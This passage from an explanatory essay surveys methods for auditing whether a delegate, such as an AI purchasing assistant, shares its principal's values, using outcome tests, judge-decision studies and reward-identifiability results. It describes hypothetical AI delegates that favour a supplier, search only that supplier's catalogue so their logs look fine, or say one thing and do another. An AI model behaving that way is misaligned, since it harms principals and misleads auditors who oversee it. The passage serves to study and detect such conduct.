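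Participants also chose which kind of information an agent should use when acting for them. Excluding ties, 44% picked the less accurate agent, which is not significantly different from chance. They had not seen either agent at work, but experience might not have helped much. Suppose one person's agents differed by 3 percentage points in accuracy, the average gap, and disagreed on 25% of questions. When they disagreed, the better agent would be right 14 times for every 11 times the other was. The person would need about 3,000 questions to tell reliably which agent was better.

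### When the delegate knows more

A delegate may choose differently from the principal because it has better information. Suppose the office assistant decides whether to buy equipment that is sometimes faulty. Compared with not buying, a working item earns the principal $10 and a faulty one costs $90, so buying is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is below 10%. If the assistant buys an item the principal would have turned down, it may know that the manufacturer has fixed a problem, or it may be pursuing some other goal.

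Data on outcomes can help separate these explanations. If the assistant has accurate beliefs and the principal's values, it never buys an item when it puts the chance of a fault above 10%. In the long run, no group of its purchases should have a fault rate above 10%, whatever private information it had. Economists use similar comparisons, called outcome tests, to look for discrimination. To detect that a group's fault rate exceeds 10%, the auditor needs about 710 purchases from that group if the true rate is 14%, and about 10,200 if it is 11%.

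This test can miss a large bias. Suppose the assistant overvalues every purchase by $4, so it buys whenever the chance of a fault is below 14%. If the items it buys have fault chances spread evenly between 0 and 14%, only 7% of the items turn out faulty and the assistant passes. The most useful evidence comes from borderline purchases, which the auditor may be unable to identify without the assistant's information.

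A fault rate above 10% doesn't prove that the assistant has different goals, because it may just be bad at predicting faults. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows when choices can be attributed to a mistake rather than to unusual preferences or private information. Its main application is to New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial based partly on the risk that they won't appear in court.

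Rambachan proves that this requires two kinds of assumption:

- **Some recorded characteristics affect only the judge's predictions.** For example, a defendant's race might affect how much a judge minds releasing someone who then misses court, while a history of missed hearings affects only the judge's estimate of the risk. If every characteristic could affect the judge's values, those values could explain almost any pattern of decisions.
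- **There is some limit on what the detained defendants would have done.** Nobody observes whether they would have appeared in court. Without a limit, the judge might have had perfect private information about them.

Random assignment of cases to judges can supply the limit. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants with a certain history, and 20% of those released miss court, which is 18% of all such defendants. The other 10% might all have appeared or all have missed court, so the overall rate if everyone were released would be between 18% and 28%. A stricter judge with the same mix of cases releases 60%, of whom 15% miss court, or 9% of the total. The 40% this judge detains must account for the remaining 9 to 19 percentage points, so between 22.5% and 47.5% of them would have missed court.

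Now suppose the stricter judge also released defendants with a different history, and 50% of them missed court. If the two groups do not differ in any way that could affect the judge's values, the judge has ranked them wrongly, because no private information could justify releasing the riskier group while detaining members of the safer one under any preferences the model allows. Rambachan found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind between 2008 and 2013. They responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and high-risk defendants. An algorithm that disagreed with these judges could be serving their goals better than they did.

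Passing this test is not enough for an alignment audit, because it means only that *some* values and private information could explain the choices. But the same model gives the range of risk thresholds that fit the record, and the auditor can check whether the principal's 10% lies in that range. A purchasing auditor may also be able to buy a random sample of the items the assistant rejected and see how many are faulty, which would replace the limits on the missing outcomes with a direct estimate.

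An auditor can also ask an AI delegate what it believes. Yamin and colleagues combine a language model's stated probabilities with its estimated utilities to attribute losses either to false beliefs or to misaligned preferences. This works only if the model acts on the beliefs it states. Otherwise, an assistant's bias toward a supplier could look like an honest belief that the supplier's products are more reliable. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops tests of this assumption, which apply even to agents that don't maximise expected utility exactly. Outcome data also help, because the auditor can compare the stated fault rates with the real ones.

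### Options the delegate never considered

Choosing A when B is available reveals a preference for A only if the chooser noticed B. Dohmen and Gerasimou list limited attention among six common explanations for why people choose differently when they see the same menu again. Limited attention can also make a careless delegate look biased.

Suppose an assistant has no bias but overlooks the competitor's offer in 2% of decisions and buys from the favoured supplier instead. In half of those cases, the favoured supplier's offer is better anyway. If the assistant makes every other choice correctly, it disagrees with the principal in 1% of decisions, as often as an assistant with a $2 bias. Like the earlier assistant that erred at random, it costs the principal fifty times as much as the biased one. The size of its mistakes distinguishes it from the biased assistant, since a $2 bias never causes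 a mistake that costs more than $2.

If the record doesn't show which options the delegate considered, the auditor has to make an assumption about what it noticed. Economists often assume that removing an option the chooser overlooked doesn't change which other options they notice. Suppose the assistant picks A from a menu of A, B and C, but picks C when B is removed. Under this assumption, it must have noticed B in the original menu, so choosing A reveals that it prefers A to B. But ordinary purchasing logs may never include both menus. And if removing B doesn't change the choice, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant rejected B or never saw it.

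An auditor who writes the menus can run a simpler check by making the competitor $50 cheaper. An assistant with a small bias will take that offer whenever it notices the offer. If the assistant overlooks 2% of such offers, 149 of these menus give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing it miss at least one.

An AI agent's search log may show which offers it retrieved, but the auditor should not assume that no others were available. An agent that searches only the favoured supplier's catalogue, then picks the best item it finds, will agree with the principal on every menu in its log, even though it built those menus in a biased way.

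### Different aims that produce the same choices

The delegate's aims may remain ambiguous even if the auditor knows every menu and every choice. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a chooser as a reward function, which scores possible actions, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. They prove that an observer who sees only what the chooser does, and assumes nothing about the planner, can fit any reward function to any behaviour.

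| What the assistant values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| What the principal values | It takes the best option |
| The exact opposite | It takes the worst option by its own values |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed list of responses |

All three assistants would make the same choices on the recorded menus. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the second explanation is about as simple as the first, and explanations like the third are among the simplest of all. This part of their argument is less secure than the proof, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. They acknowledge that the result fails in some contrived languages.

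An auditor who cares only about behaviour on familiar menus can ignore these differences. They matter more when the auditor interprets the principal's choices, which is closer to Armstrong and Mindermann's subject of inferring human preferences. The auditor can't tell from the principal's old purchases whether the principal overlooked the $2 discount or disliked the supplier. To decide, the auditor needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, such as that the principal would want to take a hidden discount into account.

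Less extreme ambiguities can also remain however much data is collected. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows this for several common kinds of data. Suppose the two suppliers' offers always differ in value by more than $3. An unbiased assistant and one with a $3 bias will always make the same choices if neither makes random errors. If competition later narrows the difference to $1, the biased assistant will start to make wrong choices.

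*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) identifies another case, which arises when people compare short pieces of behaviour. Suppose two delegates negotiate with suppliers, and one loses a point for every message it sends while the other gains a point. If an auditor asks them to compare excerpts of five messages each, they will rank the excerpts in the same order, because the points for length cancel. In a real negotiation, the first would try to finish quickly and the second to keep talking. Comparing excerpts of different lengths would reveal the difference.

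*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with this problem by grouping all the reward functions that a given kind of data cannot separate. An auditor doesn't need to know which member of the group is correct if all of them would lead to acceptable choices in the delegate's job. If some would lead to unacceptable choices, the auditor needs different menus, because more of the same ones cannot separate the group.

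Stronger assumptions can remove the ambiguity. Suleymanov assumes that an AI's choices mix two Luce rules, one for the human's preferences and one for the AI's, and proves that the AI's alignment can then be recovered from those choices alone, except in special cases. A Luce rule gives each option a fixed weight and chooses it with probability equal to its share of the menu's total weight. Under a single Luce rule, adding a third option never changes the odds between the first two. Buchanan and Foster found that language models sometimes violate this property, and an auditor who fitted Suleymanov's model to such choices might mistake the violation for a second set of preferences.

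### Delegating despite a divergence

A principal may still do better with a misaligned delegate than without one. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether to delegate depends on the delegate's alignment, its accuracy and the options it can obtain. A principal who hands over every possible decision needs a delegate with near-perfect alignment. For a limited job, the delegate only needs to produce better results on average than the principal would alone.

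In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −$5, $3 or $8. Opening it earns her $2 on average. Bob learns one of the amounts that is *not* in the box, but he values opening it at either $4 more or $3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. If Bob shared Alice's values, his choices would earn her $2.33 on average. With his actual values, they earn her $1.92. His information is worth 33 cents to her and his misalignment costs her 42 cents, so she should decide for herself.

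The paper appears to reach the wrong conclusion in another example, where Alice can pay Bob $50 to decide whether to open a box containing −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Bob's attitude to risk differs from hers. The paper concludes that she should delegate, but Bob's choices earn her only $22.92 on average before the fee. She would therefore lose about $27 on average by hiring him, and nothing by leaving the box closed.

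In the purchasing example, the assistant's accuracy can make up for a surprisingly large bias. If the principal's choice noise consists entirely of mistakes, then at a noise scale of 0.1 those mistakes cost an average of 82 cents per purchase. The table shows how large the assistant's bias can be before the principal would do better alone.

| Assistant's noise scale, compared with the principal's | Break-even bias |
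|---|---|
| The same | $0 |
| 1% lower | $2.60 |
| 10% lower | $7.90 |
| 50% lower | $15.70 |
| No noise | $18.10 |

An assistant that is only 1% less noisy than the principal is therefore worth using despite a $2 bias, even if the principal's time is worth nothing. Similarly, a 10% chance of a $20 bias has an expected cost of 10 cents per purchase, much less than the 82 cents an error-free assistant would save. However, if the principal's choices vary because their needs change from day to day, a steadier assistant may miss those changes, and the savings could disappear.

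More information doesn't always make a misaligned delegate more useful. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) studies a choice between two actions when both parties' preferences are known. Delegating is strictly better only if the delegate's information could lead it to choose either action and the principal, after seeing that information, would agree with either choice.

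The assistant that adds $4 to the value of every equipment purchase buys when the chance of a fault is below 14%, while the principal buys only when it is below 10%. At 16%, neither would buy without more information. Suppose the assistant then sees an inspection report that changes the chance to 12% or 20%, with equal probability. It buys at 12%, which costs the principal $2 on average, so delegating loses the principal $1 per offer. A more informative report might change the chance to 4% or 28%, again with equal probability. The assistant would then buy only at 4%, and delegating would gain the principal $3 per offer.

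In this last case, showing that the assistant's bias is between zero and $4 would be enough to justify delegating, because the principal would agree with the assistant's decision after either report. The auditor doesn't need to measure the bias exactly.

A principal can also delegate only some decisions. Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the New York judges who made systematic mistakes. Those mistakes occurred with defendants whose risk was predictably very low or very high. Using the algorithm only for these defendants did at least as well as the judges and improved the worst-case results by up to 20%. Using it for every defendant worsened the worst-case results by up to 25% under some ways of weighing missed court dates against detention.
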